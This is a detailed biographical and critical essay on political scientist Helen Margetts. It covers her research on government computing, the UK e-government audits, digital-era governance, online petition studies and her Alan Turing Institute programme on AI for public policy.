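# Helen Margetts: a career in political science, internet research and AI policy

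## From computer programmer to political scientist, 1984–2004

Helen Margetts is a British political scientist who studies how digital technology changes government, public policy and political participation. She worked in computing at two private companies from 1984 to 1990, did research at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) from 1991 to 1994, and lectured at Birkbeck, University of London, from 1994 to 1999. She was then a professor at University College London (UCL) and director of its School of Public Policy until 2004. In October 2004 she became Professor of Society and the Internet at the University of Oxford's Oxford Internet Institute, and she directed the institute from 2011 to 2018. From 2018 to 2025 she directed the Public Policy Programme at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. On 22 June 2026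 LSE (2026) announced her appointment as Professor of Political Science and Public Policy and director of its Data Science Institute. Older biographies are out of date, and *Professor Helen Margetts FBA* (British Academy) still lists the Turing and Oxford posts as current.

### From industry to LSE

Margetts took a first degree in mathematics at the University of Bristol. According to the British Academy, she was a computer programmer at Rank Xerox, the photocopier company, from 1984 to 1987, and a systems analyst at the oil company Amoco from 1987 to 1990. (A systems analyst works out what an organisation needs a computer system to do.) But the Oxford Internet Institute wrote in *Helen Margetts becomes University of Oxford's Professor of Society and the Internet* (2004) that she was back in full or part-time study at LSE in 1989, so either she studied for her master's degree while working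 at Amoco or one of the dates is a year out.

Margetts described those years in an interview with Pearson, *The Risk of Inequity is Always There, Wherever You've Got AI*. She said she learned in industry that large bureaucracies are supposed to be rational but quite often do irrational things. When she pointed this out to colleagues, they agreed that it was very interesting and asked when the new accounting system would be ready.

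She was interested in politics and took a master's in politics and public policy at LSE, finishing in 1990. The course covered political ideas, public policy and public administration, and she was struck that "nobody ever mentioned computers". She assumed that government must have very large systems, and wanted to know where they were, how they were shaping government and whether they could make it work better. She was recalling this more than thirty years later, but she made the same complaint in more academic language in her 1996 doctoral thesis, so she probably didn't reshape the story in hindsight.

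### The thesis and the 1999 book

Margetts (1996), in *Computerisation in American and British central government 1975-95*, studied how the two governments bought, built and regulated computer systems over those twenty years. She started from the idea that a government has a small set of tools for acting on society: spending money, which political scientists in this tradition call "treasure"; using legal authority; collecting and giving out information; and using its own staff and organisation. She argued that computers had become integral to these tools. A benefit payment, for instance, is spending that a program calculates and issues, so a study of policy that ignores the program misses a good part of how the policy is carried out.

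Margetts argued that information technology mattered to government, but that its effects depended on how governments regulated it, whom they hired to build it and what they still understood about it themselves. She disagreed both with traditional writers on public administration, who paid little attention to computers, and with writers she grouped under "modernism", who believed information technology had the power to transform government radically.

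The United States and Britain were sensible countries to compare because they had similar cultures and agency structures and bought from similar contractors. If computerisation went differently in the two countries, the likely explanations were their different legal systems, contracting traditions and approaches to regulation. She found trouble in both, for opposite reasons. In Washington, multiplying rules and competing oversight bodies periodically threatened to stifle new systems. In London there was hardly any central guidance, and departments risked losing control of both administration and policy. Since the 1970s both governments had also stopped producing leading-edge systems themselves. She concluded that by 1995 they stood outside a process driven by contractors.

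The book, *Information Technology in Government* (Margetts, 1999), followed three years later. It has a chapter on each of four agencies: the Benefits Agency and the Inland Revenue in Britain, and the Social Security Administration and the Internal Revenue Service in the United States. These agencies pay benefits or collect taxes, so they handle enormous numbers of routine calculations, and they computerised early and heavily.

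Take the Social Security Administration, which pays American federal pensions and disability benefits. In 1982 it announced a Systems Modernization Plan to restructure and extensively upgrade its data-handling systems. As the Office of Technology Assessment recorded in *The Social Security Administration and Information Technology* (1986), the agency told Congress that without the plan there might be serious disruption of its services. In her thesis Margetts named three risks that large government computer projects of this period ran, and it is easy to see how each arises here:

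- **Central oversight.** Congress had to judge a technical plan on the word of the agency that wanted the money, and the price of wrongly refusing was late pensions. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on such matters, published its special report four years after the agency announced the plan.
- **Policy flexibility.** Once the rules of entitlement live in software, a change in the law takes effect only when somebody has rewritten the programs. The state of the code then limits what legislators can do quickly.
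- **Grand designs.** An agency that replaces its systems under a single plan has to go on paying people from the old ones while it builds the new, and it may not discover a mistake in the design until much of the money has gone.

Four agencies in two countries can illustrate this argument better than they can test it. Heavy and light regulation both ended badly, so the cases don't show how much regulation a government should have, but they do support her narrower point that both governments had given up control of the technology their policies depended on. She also predicted that the choices officials had made about computers over the previous twenty years would decide which policies their successors could adopt. The website studies described below found some evidence for this.

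The thesis won the Political Studies Association's Walter Bagehot prize in 1997. The association awards the prize for the best dissertation in government and public administration, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Ursula Hackett wins Sir Walter Bagehot Dissertation Prize 2014*.

### Birkbeck, UCL and the partnership with Dunleavy

Margetts had been teaching for two years when she finished her doctorate. She had worked as a researcher at LSE from 1991 to 1994 before becoming a lecturer in politics at Birkbeck. Sources differ on when she moved to UCL. The British Academy and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Helen Margetts OBE* list her as professor and director of the School of Public Policy from 1999, while Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *Porträt von Prof. Dr. Helen Margetts* dates the directorship from 2000.

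In December 1999 the National Audit Office (NAO), the independent body that audits UK central government and reports to Parliament, described her as "Dr Helen Margetts (from University College London)". She also gave UCL as her affiliation in April 2000, on a conference paper by Bastow, Dunleavy and colleagues (2000), *The Advent of a 'Digital State' and Government-business Relations*. By April 2002 the NAO was calling her "Professor". So she was certainly at UCL before the end of 1999. She may well have become a professor after moving there, and if the NAO had her title right, she did so after the 1999 report went to press. The year she became director remains in dispute.

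LSE, her new employer, credits her with being UCL's first Professor of Political Science and with transforming the School into a leading institution, but the record gives this praise only limited support. According to UCL's submission to REF 2021, the national assessment of university research, the School dated from 1997, before she arrived. The International Public Policy Association's *UCL School of Public Policy* dates the build-up of the School's core academic staff from 2001 onwards, which began while she was there. The Department of Political Science was formally established in 2005, the year after she left.

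Margetts's most productive collaboration in these years was with Patrick Dunleavy. LSE's *Professor Patrick Dunleavy* lists him as a professor of government there from 1989 to 2020. In 1992, while Margetts was a researcher at the School, he founded the LSE Public Policy Group, which does research for outside bodies. The two wrote together on electoral systems, including the work of the Jenkins Commission, which the Blair government set up in 1997 to find an alternative to first-past-the-post voting. They then spent a good deal of time counting government websites, and later worked with colleagues to develop "digital-era governance", an account of public-sector reform organised around digital technology.

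### Three audits of government on the web

E-government is public bodies' use of the internet and related technology to give information and deliver services. Ministers were promising a lot of it in the late 1990s, and *Government on the Web* (1999), a National Audit Office (NAO) report, was the first attempt to measure how much existed. The report was a value-for-money study, the NAO's term for an examination of how economically, efficiently and effectively public bodies spend. The NAO contracted out the whole study, which it had never done before, to an LSE team under Dunleavy and Margetts. The NAO noted at the time that this was also the first such report it had published on the web.

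The study centred on a census of central government websites. In November and December 1998, graduate researchers searched for the sites of 315 bodies using the government's index site (open.gov.uk), the British versions of three search engines, and a tool that queried several engines at once. They found sites for 190 bodies, or 60 per cent, of which only 130 were on the government's index. They then coded each site for features that two people could agree on, such as whether it gave a postal address or let users download a form. Most sites were electronic brochures. Nine in ten described what the agency did, but only one in six let users download any form and one in eight let them submit one online. Three sites offered an email link to a minister, and one still advertised a job eighteen months after the closing date.

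The team also sent a questionnaire to the heads of these organisations in May 1999, and the answers were rosier. Over a third of those with a site said that it had downloadable forms, about twice the share that the coders had found. Some of that gap may be real progress over five months, and some may come from who chose to reply. But many chief executives also answered "don't know" to questions about their own sites, which makes the census the better guide. (The response rate itself is slightly muddled: 75 per cent in the summary and 71 per cent in the body of the report. The 226 replies reported there fit the lower figure.)

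The report examined two departments more closely. The Department of Trade and Industry group ran its sites well, but the Department of Social Security group had busy sites, tiny budgets, no overall plan and no way for citizens to do anything online. Until shortly before the report came out, only eight of the Benefits Agency's 75,000 staff could see the agency's website, as Public Finance reported in *Whitehall is just too slow on the Web* (1999).

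The best-known figure in the study is a saving of £7.7 million a year. The Department of Social Security took about 160 million phone calls a year, at a minimum cost of about £2.40 each. If two per cent of them, or 3.2 million, became website visits at almost no extra cost, the department would save roughly that amount. The team rightly called this saving theoretical, since someone who looks up a benefit online may phone anyway. In its press summary, however, the NAO called potential savings "enormous".

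The team attributed the slow progress partly to incentives. A firm that innovates can win customers from its rivals, but a government department has no rivals. Web spending was also so small that senior managers barely noticed it, so nobody was specifically responsible for it. The team warned against waiting too long, with an argument that comes almost directly from Margetts's thesis. One of government's tools is its central place in society's information networks, because people give it information for free and listen to what it tells them. A government that is missing from the web loses that place and has to rely on law, money and staff, which cost much more.

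They were also unimpressed by the official target. Tony Blair had promised that by 2002 people would be able to conduct a quarter of their transactions with government electronically, which included phone calls and computerised payments. The Department of Social Security group was on course to reach 25 per cent only because computerised payments counted. The team recommended reporting web transactions separately. It also asked every agency with a site to publish its usage and rough costs each year, and wanted the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, to survey both annually.

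In March 2000, three months after the report, the Prime Minister brought the deadline for putting all services online forward from 2008 to 2005, and officials tightened the definition of "electronic". The timing alone can't show that the report led to these changes. An extra £1 billion followed over three years from April 2001.

*Government on the Web II* (Dunleavy, Margetts and colleagues, 2002), the team's second study, found that central government sites had made considerable progress on basic features. The number of central bodies without a site had fallen to 66 out of 376, according to *e-envoy office is not delivering, says PAC* (Public Finance, 2002). In 1999 the team had suggested relaunching open.gov.uk under a better name. The government replaced it with UK Online in 2001, but the transition from the old site, which people had actually used, was difficult, and in 2002 the team judged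 the new site to be poorly designed.

The advice about measurement had little effect. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had backed it in 2000, asking the Office of the e-Envoy, the Cabinet Office unit in charge of e-government, to publish systematic figures on web traffic, take-up of online services and the condition of government sites. It also wanted a method for justifying what departments spent on the web. Two years later Dunleavy and colleagues found only "limited progress". The unit had begun asking departments about take-up, but most had very little information to give. Its own indicator counted the services available online regardless of how many people needed or used them, so a department could get full marks for services nobody used. The committee's chair, Edward Leigh, told Public Finance that he was frustrated. His complaint carries some weight because Dunleavy and colleagues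 were otherwise the only ones judging whether the government had followed their own advice.

The 2002 study also challenged the computer industry's five-stage ladder of e-government: a basic site, electronic publishing, interactive publishing, transactions, and finally services joined up across the whole of government. The team objected that the ladder confuses how advanced an agency is with what kind of agency it is. A tax office has millions of transactions to put online, but a policy department has few, so on this model the department looks stuck halfway up or concludes that it needn't bother. In the team's preferred model, agencies start from a basic site and may end at joined-up government, but they can get there through publishing, interactive information, simple transactions or full online accounts, depending on what they are for.

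Both studies also give modest support to the prediction in Margetts's thesis that old computing decisions would limit later choices, though the examples concern delay more than policy. In 1999 the Benefits Agency's planned internal network had to wait for large IT investments that stretched into 2001. Customs and Excise developed a new website in 2000 but didn't launch it until the end of 2001 because it was busy installing new desktop computers.

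In 2003 the Political Studies Association gave Margetts and Dunleavy its "Political Scientists Making a Difference" award. The award was partly for this series, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Helen Margetts*, although only two of the reports existed by then.

The third report, the National Audit Office's *Government on the internet* (2007), came after Margetts had moved to Oxford, and the team now drew on both LSE and the Oxford Internet Institute. It put the annual running cost of central government websites at £208 million. Users rated the sites reasonably well, but the team's census showed that quality had improved only slightly since 2001, and up to a third of sites may have fallen short of modern accessibility standards for disabled people. In response, the government decided to move most services to two "supersites", Directgov for citizens and Business Link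 for firms, and to close 551 of the 951 surplus sites it had reviewed. Directgov's traffic was growing fast, but only two per cent of internet users in the team's survey could name it without a prompt. The first report had asked agencies eight years earlier to publish what their websites cost and who used them, but about a quarter of government organisations still had poor data on cost, and some knew far more about their users than others.

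## The Oxford Internet Institute, 2004–2018

Margetts joined the Oxford Internet Institute (OII) in October 2004. The University of Oxford had set it up in 2001 as a department for the study of the internet and society. Its founding donor, the philanthropist Dame Stephanie Shirley, also endowed Margetts's chair in Society and the Internet. The OII lists her as director of research until September 2009 and then as director of graduate studies, though the end date it gives for the second post is a month before the start date. She was also the founding editor-in-chief of *Policy and Internet*, an academic journal that first appeared in 2009. Much of what she published in her first years at Oxford grew out of work she had begun in London.

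### Digital-era governance

In 2006 Margetts, Dunleavy and their colleagues Simon Bastow and Jane Tinkler published a book, *Digital Era Governance*. In an article the same year, *New public management is dead. Long live digital-era governance*, they argued that digital-era governance was replacing new public management as a way of running the public sector.

New public management is a set of reforms that many governments, Britain's among the keenest, made from the 1980s on. They split large departments into separate agencies, introduced competition for work that officials had always done, and paid for results. The reforms went far in government computing. In 1994 the responsible minister, William Waldegrave, argued that government should stop developing information technology. Bastow and colleagues cited press figures that put contractors' share of civil service IT budgets at 23 per cent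 in 1993 and projected 54 per cent for 2000. National Savings, the government's savings bank, transferred 4,000 of its 4,150 staff to Siemens. One American company, EDS, held 44 per cent of the market for the largest contracts.

For the book, the team compared how seven countries ran the computer systems behind taxation, immigration and other public services. They found that government IT tended to go worse where IT companies had more market power. The Netherlands did best and Britain worst, as Craig Berry noted in a review reprinted in LSE's *Journal Reviews of Digital Era Governance*. The team objected to markets that a few firms dominated and to officials who had stopped paying attention, but not to competition as practised in the United States or to the close ties between government and suppliers in Japan. In one story in the book, Fujitsu's directors rush to London in alarm because their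 British subsidiary has abandoned a public contract. In Britain this was "no more than par for the course", but a supplier that did it in Japan could expect never to work for the state again.

Seven countries are too few to separate the effect of supplier power from the other differences between countries such as Britain and the Netherlands. But the mechanism is plausible, because an agency that has sent its programmers to work for the contractor has hardly anyone left who can tell whether the contractor's price is fair. Margetts had raised the same concern in her thesis, and there was now evidence for it from five more countries.

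The team thought new public management was over because its side effects were forcing governments to reverse it and digital technology made different arrangements possible. They named three themes that would replace it. The examples here date from after 2006 and come from later work by Dunleavy and his co-authors.

- **Reintegration** puts back together what the earlier reforms split up or contracted out. After 2010 the Government Digital Service, a team in the Cabinet Office, led a move to bring digital expertise back inside the British government.
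- **Needs-based holism** organises services around a person's circumstances, so that people don't have to know which department does what. Dunleavy and Evans (2019), in *Australian administrative elites and the challenges of digital-era change*, described an Australian portal, myGov, that links to taxation, welfare and immigration services.
- **Digitalisation** makes the digital process the normal way of working, where before it was an extra on top of the paper one. Customs and immigration once needed a great deal of clerical labour, and some of their systems now handle cases without an official touching them.

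The main objection was that new public management didn't look dead. Justin Keen, a professor at Leeds who reviewed the book favourably, wrote that in England it was easy to find such policies in every public service. The Labour government talked about joining up services but went back to contracts and low trust "at the slightest prompting". He expected the two approaches to coexist for some time.

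Margetts and Dunleavy had two answers. The first was that events supported their argument. Dunleavy and Margetts (2010), in *The second wave of digital era governance*, argued that new public management had not come back after the financial crisis of 2008, even though the heavy pressure on public spending should have favoured it. In the journal version, *The second wave of digital-era governance* (2013), they added that digital-era changes had survived austerity well while governments had rolled back key parts of new public management. They also saw the start of a second wave of changes, which the social web had helped to set off. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because governments facing deep cuts pushed services online largely to save money. The survival of digital projects may show only that ministers expected them to be cheap.

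Their other answer conceded much of Keen's point. In the 2013 paper they called digital-era governance a "quasi-paradigm". A paradigm in science is supposed to replace the one before it, but management doctrines only compete to seem plausible, and as Dunleavy and Evans later explained the idea, one may form a layer on top of another. This is a sensible view of how governments change, but it is hard to reconcile with the title of the 2006 article.

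A more awkward challenge came from inside the OII while Margetts was running it. In a doctoral thesis, *Digital era local government in England*, Nicholls (2016) used a dataset covering the whole UK government web and concluded that the experience of local government did not support theories of this kind. Margetts and Dunleavy had meant their theory to describe the public sector in general, but the original research was on national agencies, so the theory may fit local councils poorly. In *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, Dunleavy and Margetts (2023) later accepted that joined-up services in the lower tiers of government were developing "more slowly than we anticipated".

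In the same article they complained that many commentators had read the 2006 article without the book and taken digital-era governance to be merely the opposite of new public management. They also denied being technological determinists, people who think technology dictates how society changes. They argued that technology has strong effects, but that organisations and politics shape those effects. Their third wave concerns data and artificial intelligence. A traditional bureaucracy reduces each case to a few entries on a form and discards the rest, whereas a police force whose officers wear video cameras keeps nearly everything and can later check the recordings to answer questions that nobody had thought of at the time.

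Whatever its faults as a prediction, the idea has been widely cited. The 2006 book and article together had more than 5,000 citations by 2023, according to their authors.

Margetts's other book of these years was *The Tools of Government in the Digital Age* (2007), written with the political scientist Christopher Hood. In 1983 Hood had set out the scheme of government tools that she used in her thesis. A government can use each tool either to find something out or to get something done. An electronic tax return, for example, uses legal authority to collect information, while an electronic tag uses it to control where an offender goes. The categories don't depend on any particular technology, so they are useful for comparing paper filing systems, databases and later technologies.

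### Director of the institute

Margetts became the OII's second director on 1 October 2011. She succeeded William Dutton, who had held the post since 2002 and stayed on as Professor of Internet Studies. In the OII's press release, she said she wanted to develop the methods and theory to understand how individuals behave on the internet, and through that how people act collectively in politics, economics and society (Oxford Internet Institute, 2011). She wanted the institute to draw on many disciplines and feed its results directly into policymaking and design.

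LSE says that she doubled the size of the institute and established it as a world-class centre. It doesn't say whether staff, students or income doubled, and it gives no figures, so the first claim is impossible to judge. The second is doubtful, because when she took over in 2011, the head of Oxford's Social Sciences Division was already calling the OII one of the world's leading institutes in its field, and he gave the credit to Dutton. Both statements come from announcements of new appointments, where people tend to be generous with praise.

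By 2011 Margetts held a professorial fellowship from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, to work out which parts of political science needed revising now that so many people used the internet. She had also begun running experiments on how people behave politically online. The largest result of this work was a long study of petitions. She stepped down as director in April 2018, the year she began directing the Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme on secondment from Oxford.

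### Who signs what, and why

Margetts did the petition research with Peter John, a political scientist then at UCL and later at King's College London, and two OII colleagues, the data scientist Scott Hale and the computational social scientist Taha Yasseri. Petitions suited them because the British government ran its own petition website, which kept a record of every attempt, while failed paper petitions were rarely kept. In Eurozine's *The unpredictability of politics in the age of social media*, Margetts explained that researchers can use data of this kind to see what people actually did, rather than what they think they did, as in a survey.

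Most petitions failed. On the first site, which ran on the Downing Street website from 2006 to 2011, a petition needed 500 signatures to get an official response, and only 5 per cent reached that number. On the site that replaced it in August 2011, 0.7 per cent of petitions reached the 10,000 signatures needed for a response, and 0.1 per cent reached the 100,000 needed for a parliamentary debate. The first day mattered a great deal, and a petition that had 100,000 signatures after three months had typically collected 3,000 in its first ten hours.

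The team suspected that part of the explanation was social information, meaning information about what other people are doing. Somebody who signs a petition in the street has little idea how many others have signed, but online the number is next to the button. There was already evidence that such numbers matter from a 2006 experiment by Duncan Watts and colleagues. They asked people on a website to rate songs they didn't know, and varied the information they gave about each song's popularity. People gave higher ratings to the songs that seemed popular, so popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so, partly regardless of how good they were.

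A change to the petition site let the team look for the same effect in politics. In March 2012 the Cabinet Office added a box to the homepage showing the six petitions that had gained the most signatures in the past hour. The team had recorded every petition's signature count hourly since the site opened, so it could use the change as a natural experiment, comparing behaviour before and after a change that somebody else had made for other reasons. *How digital design shapes political participation* (Hale, John and colleagues, 2018) analysed 19,789 petitions submitted between August 2011 and February 2013. It tested whether the box would bring in more signatures overall or only move signatures from other petitions to the ones on display.

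The box didn't bring in more signatures. The site collected about 11,800 a day before the change and about 7,300 after it. The box probably didn't cause that fall, because interest in the new site was fading anyway. The exact figures depend on which months one includes, but the team found no increase for any choice of dates.

But people spread their signatures less evenly across petitions after the change. The team measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every petition gets the same number of signatures and close to 1 if a single petition gets them all. The weekly average rose from 0.85 in the three months before the change to 0.92 in the three months after. The number of petitions with more than 100,000 signatures rose from 3 to 14, though the team also watched the site for longer after the change.

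There is something odd about the size of this effect. Hale and colleagues estimated that about 40 per cent of visits passed through the homepage at some point. If every one of those visitors had signed a petition at the top of the box, the Gini coefficient should have risen by about (1 − 0.85) × 0.40, or 0.06. It actually rose by 0.07. The team took the close match as a sign that the box influenced almost everybody who saw it. It seems more likely that something else was pushing the same way. Petitions stayed open for a year and the site was only eight months old, so open petitions were piling up, and many must have been old ones that hardly anybody still signed. That would make the signatures look more concentrated even without a box. (The estimate is also rough, because the traffic figures come from a later period.)

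The second test avoids this problem. The team compared petitions next to each other in the list at the same moment, after subtracting each one's average over the previous 18 hours. On this measure, the petition in first place gained between 3.8 and 11.3 more signatures an hour than the one in second. Third place also did slightly better than fourth. The team found no reliable difference between the other neighbours, not even between sixth and seventh, where they had expected one because visitors had to click to see the seventh. Some of the advantage at the top may be momentum, since a petition usually reaches first place by gaining signatures quickly. Still, the two tests together are reasonable evidence that the box moved signatures towards the petitions at the very top without increasing the total.

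They also suggest that a fair number of people, whom the team called "aimless petitioners", came to the site wanting to sign something and chose what to sign once they got there.

The officials who designed the box had expected the opposite, that more people would sign but what they signed wouldn't change. The Government Digital Service sometimes tested changes by randomly showing visitors different versions of a page, but it didn't do so here. Margetts had wanted findings like this to inform policy and design. A draft, *Investigating Political Participation and Social Information Using Big Data* (2014), was public while the site was still running, but the government closed the site in 2015 and the finished paper came out three years later.

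Signatures remained unevenly distributed without it. *What, When and Where of petitions submitted to the UK Government* (2019) covers the 10,950 petitions accepted during the 2015 to 2017 parliament. Nearly two thirds got fewer than a hundred signatures, while the top ten received 30 per cent of all signatures. The pattern of signing also changed at around 10,000 and 100,000 signatures, perhaps because campaigners ease off once they have earned a response or debate.

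### Political Turbulence

In *Political Turbulence*, Margetts, John and colleagues (2016) made petitions part of a much larger argument about social media, which have created a supply of tiny political acts such as liking a post, sharing a video or signing a petition. In her Eurozine essay, Margetts gave the example of a canalside poster with an appeal for three-pound donations by text message. Very few people would write a cheque and find an envelope to give three pounds. When taking part takes so little effort, people join in who never would have before, and others can see at once that they have. Most campaigns built from such acts fail, but a few set off a chain reaction and become enormous, as in the Arab Spring.

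They argued that the resulting politics is unstable and hard to predict, and called it "chaotic pluralism". Pluralists see politics as a competition between many organised groups. In chaotic pluralism, the groups form quickly, often without leaders or organisation, and may disappear within weeks. Margetts suggested that political scientists should study this in a similar way to how other scientists study the weather.

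The book is partly a defence of small acts against people who look down on them. Margetts recalls telling a parliamentary committee around the turn of the century that party supporters might take part in party business from home, late in the evening. The chairman replied that this gave a picture of people with "nothing better to do than to press buttons". When somebody read his words back to him at a seminar in 2013, he nodded approvingly.

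Her best reply to him was the petition against road pricing, which gathered 1.8 million signatures in 2007 and is credited by many people with the government's change of policy. Small acts can have large effects, but the petition data give weaker support to the claim about unpredictability, because a petition's first ten hours are a good guide to its future. It may be impossible to predict in advance which petitions will succeed, but it should be fairly clear by the next morning which ones will fail.

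*Political Turbulence* won the Political Studies Association's W. J. M. Mackenzie prize for the best politics book in 2017. Reviewers mostly praised it but had reservations about how much social media explain. Gaber (2016), writing in Times Higher Education, thought social media had made Jeremy Corbyn's 2015 Labour leadership victory more likely, but that full halls, paid fees and actual votes had produced it. In openDemocracy, Stuart Weir, who had worked with Margetts, listed several limits that the authors accept: wealth and education still affect who gets heard, the state still brokers the deals, and movements without leaders find it hard to last.

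The sharpest criticism concerned polarisation. The authors argued that people on social media meet many conflicting views, which widens their political experience, and that there was no evidence that echo chambers were worse online than offline. Armstrong thought this too optimistic in his Hürriyet Daily News review, *Social media and new political turbulence*. He believed that people faced with so many opinions retreat into rigid stories that suit them, and that social media were deepening divisions in Turkey, though he admitted that his evidence was anecdotal.

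Later research supports the authors on participation. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* found that digital media mostly had beneficial effects on political participation. But people can take part more while growing further apart, so this doesn't answer Armstrong. The petition data don't either, because they are hourly counts of signatures and don't record what the signers had been reading or whom they had been talking to.

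## The Alan Turing Institute's public policy programme, 2018–2025

The Alan Turing Institute launched its Public Policy Programme on 9 May 2018, with Margetts as director. She had spent much of her career explaining why governments used computers badly. The Oxford Internet Institute's *OII’s Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme at the Alan Turing* (2018) lists three aims for the programme: to work with policymakers on using data to improve services and tackle long-running problems, to develop ethical foundations for using data in policy, and to restore government's role as a leader in technology. In her thesis, Margetts had argued that the British and American governments gave up that role in the 1970s.

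Margetts kept her Oxford chair, and the university seconded her to the Turing for most of her time. In her statement of interests for the Oxford Internet Institute, she wrote that the programme took money only from public sources, mostly the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a government funding body. The programme therefore depended on the government it was advising rather than on companies selling AI.

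Margetts's main collaborator was Cosmina Dorobantu, who had worked on Google's business strategy in Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa and co-founded an energy analytics company. Sources differ on Dorobantu's role. The 2018 announcement names only Margetts as leader. Dorobantu's slides for a 2020 talk, available on the European Commission's AI Watch site as Dorobantu (2022), *Rethink government with data science and AI*, list her as deputy director. By the time she joined LSE, it was describing her as co-founder and co-director (LSE, 2025), but in June 2026 it wrote that Margetts "founded and directed" the programme. Most likely, Dorobantu was there almost from the start as Margetts's deputy and later became her equal in title.

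In its 2025 announcement, LSE said the programme had more than 55 full-time researchers and over 100 public bodies as partners, from the United Nations and the World Bank to local councils. LSE also called it the world's largest programme of research on AI for the public sector. This may be true, but LSE named no other programmes for comparison and didn't make clear whether all the researchers were there at the same time.

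### The case for rethinking government

In their 2019 Nature article *Rethink government with AI*, Margetts and Dorobantu began by comparing governments with businesses. Amazon was sending goods to regional hubs before anybody had bought them, while governments had been slow to use the data they held on their citizens. In theory, governments could use those data to fit teaching to each child and healthcare to each patient's genes and way of life. They could also predict traffic deaths and street crime, and model floods, epidemics and financial crises to reduce their cost.

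Governments' record with digital technology gave reasons to doubt that this would happen soon. HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, kept crashing in 2013. Britain had spent £837 million on one component of the digital system for Universal Credit, its new welfare benefit, and then scrapped it. Canada's Phoenix payroll system had paid 62 per cent of federal employees incorrectly in each year since its launch. About one in ten eligible Australians had opted out of the country's digital health records.

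Despite this list, Margetts and Dorobantu concluded that even governments that can't run a payroll should adopt AI. Software increasingly sets prices, platforms such as Uber distribute work, and voters get information and disinformation through social media. A government that doesn't understand data and algorithms will therefore struggle to enforce regulations, protect workers or ensure fair elections. This is a strong argument for having experts in government but a weaker one for putting AI into public services, because a regulator can learn how Uber's software works without using anything similar to decide who gets a benefit.

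Margetts and Dorobantu wanted services that were responsive, efficient and fair, aims that can conflict. One of their examples was predicting when the state would need to take a child into care. In January 2020 the research body What Works for Children's Social Care published an ethics review of machine learning in that field. The review, which the programme counts among its own impacts, recommended a cautious approach.

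Three years after the *Nature* article, Margetts and Dorobantu took the argument further in *Resilient government requires data science reform*, written with the data scientist Ben MacArthur. They argued that governments needed their own approach to AI. They wanted the technology to do things that people cannot, not only to automate what people already do well. The programme's best-known study, however, was about automation.

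### Guidance, standards and online harms

When the programme began, the Alan Turing Institute was already working with the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, on a framework for explaining decisions that AI makes or helps to make, such as a bank's refusal of a loan. The programme and the regulator later wrote guidance for organisations, which the Institute describes as the first of its kind.

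EPSRC's *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) offers some outside support for the value of this sort of work. Its independent panel called the production of "the first internationally recognised guidance on AI use for policy makers" a significant achievement, but did not name the document or the programme, or say whether officials who read the guidance acted differently.

In December 2024 the Institute announced that the Council of Europe, an intergovernmental human rights organisation, had adopted Institute researchers' method for assessing the risks AI systems pose to human rights. This is a more definite outcome, because an outside body had to decide to adopt the method and anyone can check whether it did. How much the method protects people will depend on which governments and companies use it, and how seriously.

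Florian Ostmann, the programme's director of AI governance and regulatory innovation, led the Turing's work on the AI Standards Hub. A standard is an agreed specification or procedure, such as one for testing a system or documenting its data, and companies often write standards with little input from anyone else. When Ostmann moved to LSE, it said the hub had shared knowledge about AI standards, done research on them and built an international community around them (LSE, 2026). The EPSRC panel mentioned the hub as one sign that the Institute was playing a national role. That is evidence that the hub was useful, but a standard that came out differently because of the hub would be stronger evidence.

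The programme also studied online harms. In 2022 the Institute and Ofcom, the communications regulator, analysed more than 2.3 million tweets and found that seven in ten Premier League footballers had received abuse on Twitter. In two surveys from 2024, 94 per cent of people in the UK said they had seen misinformation online, and 87 per cent were concerned that deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) could affect election results.

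LSE says that the programme "informed" the Online Safety Act, the 2023 law that makes platforms responsible for protecting their users from illegal and harmful content. This is plausible, because the football study appeared while Parliament was considering the bill, and Ofcom, which co-authored the study, now enforces the Act. But a regulator's interest in research doesn't show that the research changed the law, and LSE doesn't say which provision the programme affected. The Institute's list of the programme's impacts doesn't include the Act. The two 2024 surveys came too late to have informed the Act.

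LSE's claim that the programme shaped policymaking across the Global South is just as hard to check. It may refer to a tool for setting development priorities that the United Nations Development Programme backed in 2020.

### The 84 per cent study

In March 2024 the Institute announced that AI could help automate around 84 per cent of repetitive transactions across 200 government services. The figure comes from *AI for bureaucratic productivity* (Straub, Hashem and colleagues, 2024), which lists Margetts last of eight authors. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Vincent Straub collected the data and did the analysis, and he, Youmna Hashem and Jonathan Bright drafted the text. All eight authors, including Margetts, helped to work out which tasks each service involved.

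They started with 377 online services that central government offered to citizens and businesses. The government had stopped publishing systematic figures on transactions in 2017, so they could find recorded volumes for only 118 services. They estimated the rest from each service's type and the number of visits to its web page. The total was about 965 million transactions a year, of which more than 600 million were checks by people, cameras and insurers on whether a vehicle was taxed.

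Most of those transactions only retrieve information. The team focused on the 201 services in which an official, or a system acting for one, has to decide something, such as whether to issue a passport. These handled about 143 million transactions a year. For each service, at least one author read the web page, followed the application process and used an international catalogue of 193 work tasks to list the ones government would have to carry out. The average service required about seven tasks.

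The team then classed each task as routine or non-routine, drawing on a long-standing idea in labour economics that computers can most easily take over work that follows explicit rules. A service's score was in effect the share of its tasks that were routine, so a service with six routine tasks out of eight scored 0.75. The team treated services scoring 0.75 or more as highly automatable. These made up 149 of the 201 services and accounted for 84 per cent of the 143 million transactions. They included all 20 services offered by the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency. Appeals against immigration decisions were among the least automatable.

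A service could pass the threshold with a quarter of its tasks still needing human judgement, and the team weighted all tasks equally because it had no data on how long each took. The finding therefore doesn't mean that AI could do 84 per cent of the work.

Straub and colleagues had no measure of how much of this work computers were already doing, which is the main weakness of the study. One of the most common tasks on their list was filing and storing completed documents on a computer disk, which an online form may well do automatically. Agencies that pay benefits and collect taxes had been automating routine work for decades, as Margetts had described in her thesis. The more they had automated, the more the 84 per cent reflects past computerisation rather than what AI could add. The researchers also relied mostly on desk research, without the people who ran the services, so they had to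 infer what happened inside an office from what an applicant saw. They acknowledged both limitations.

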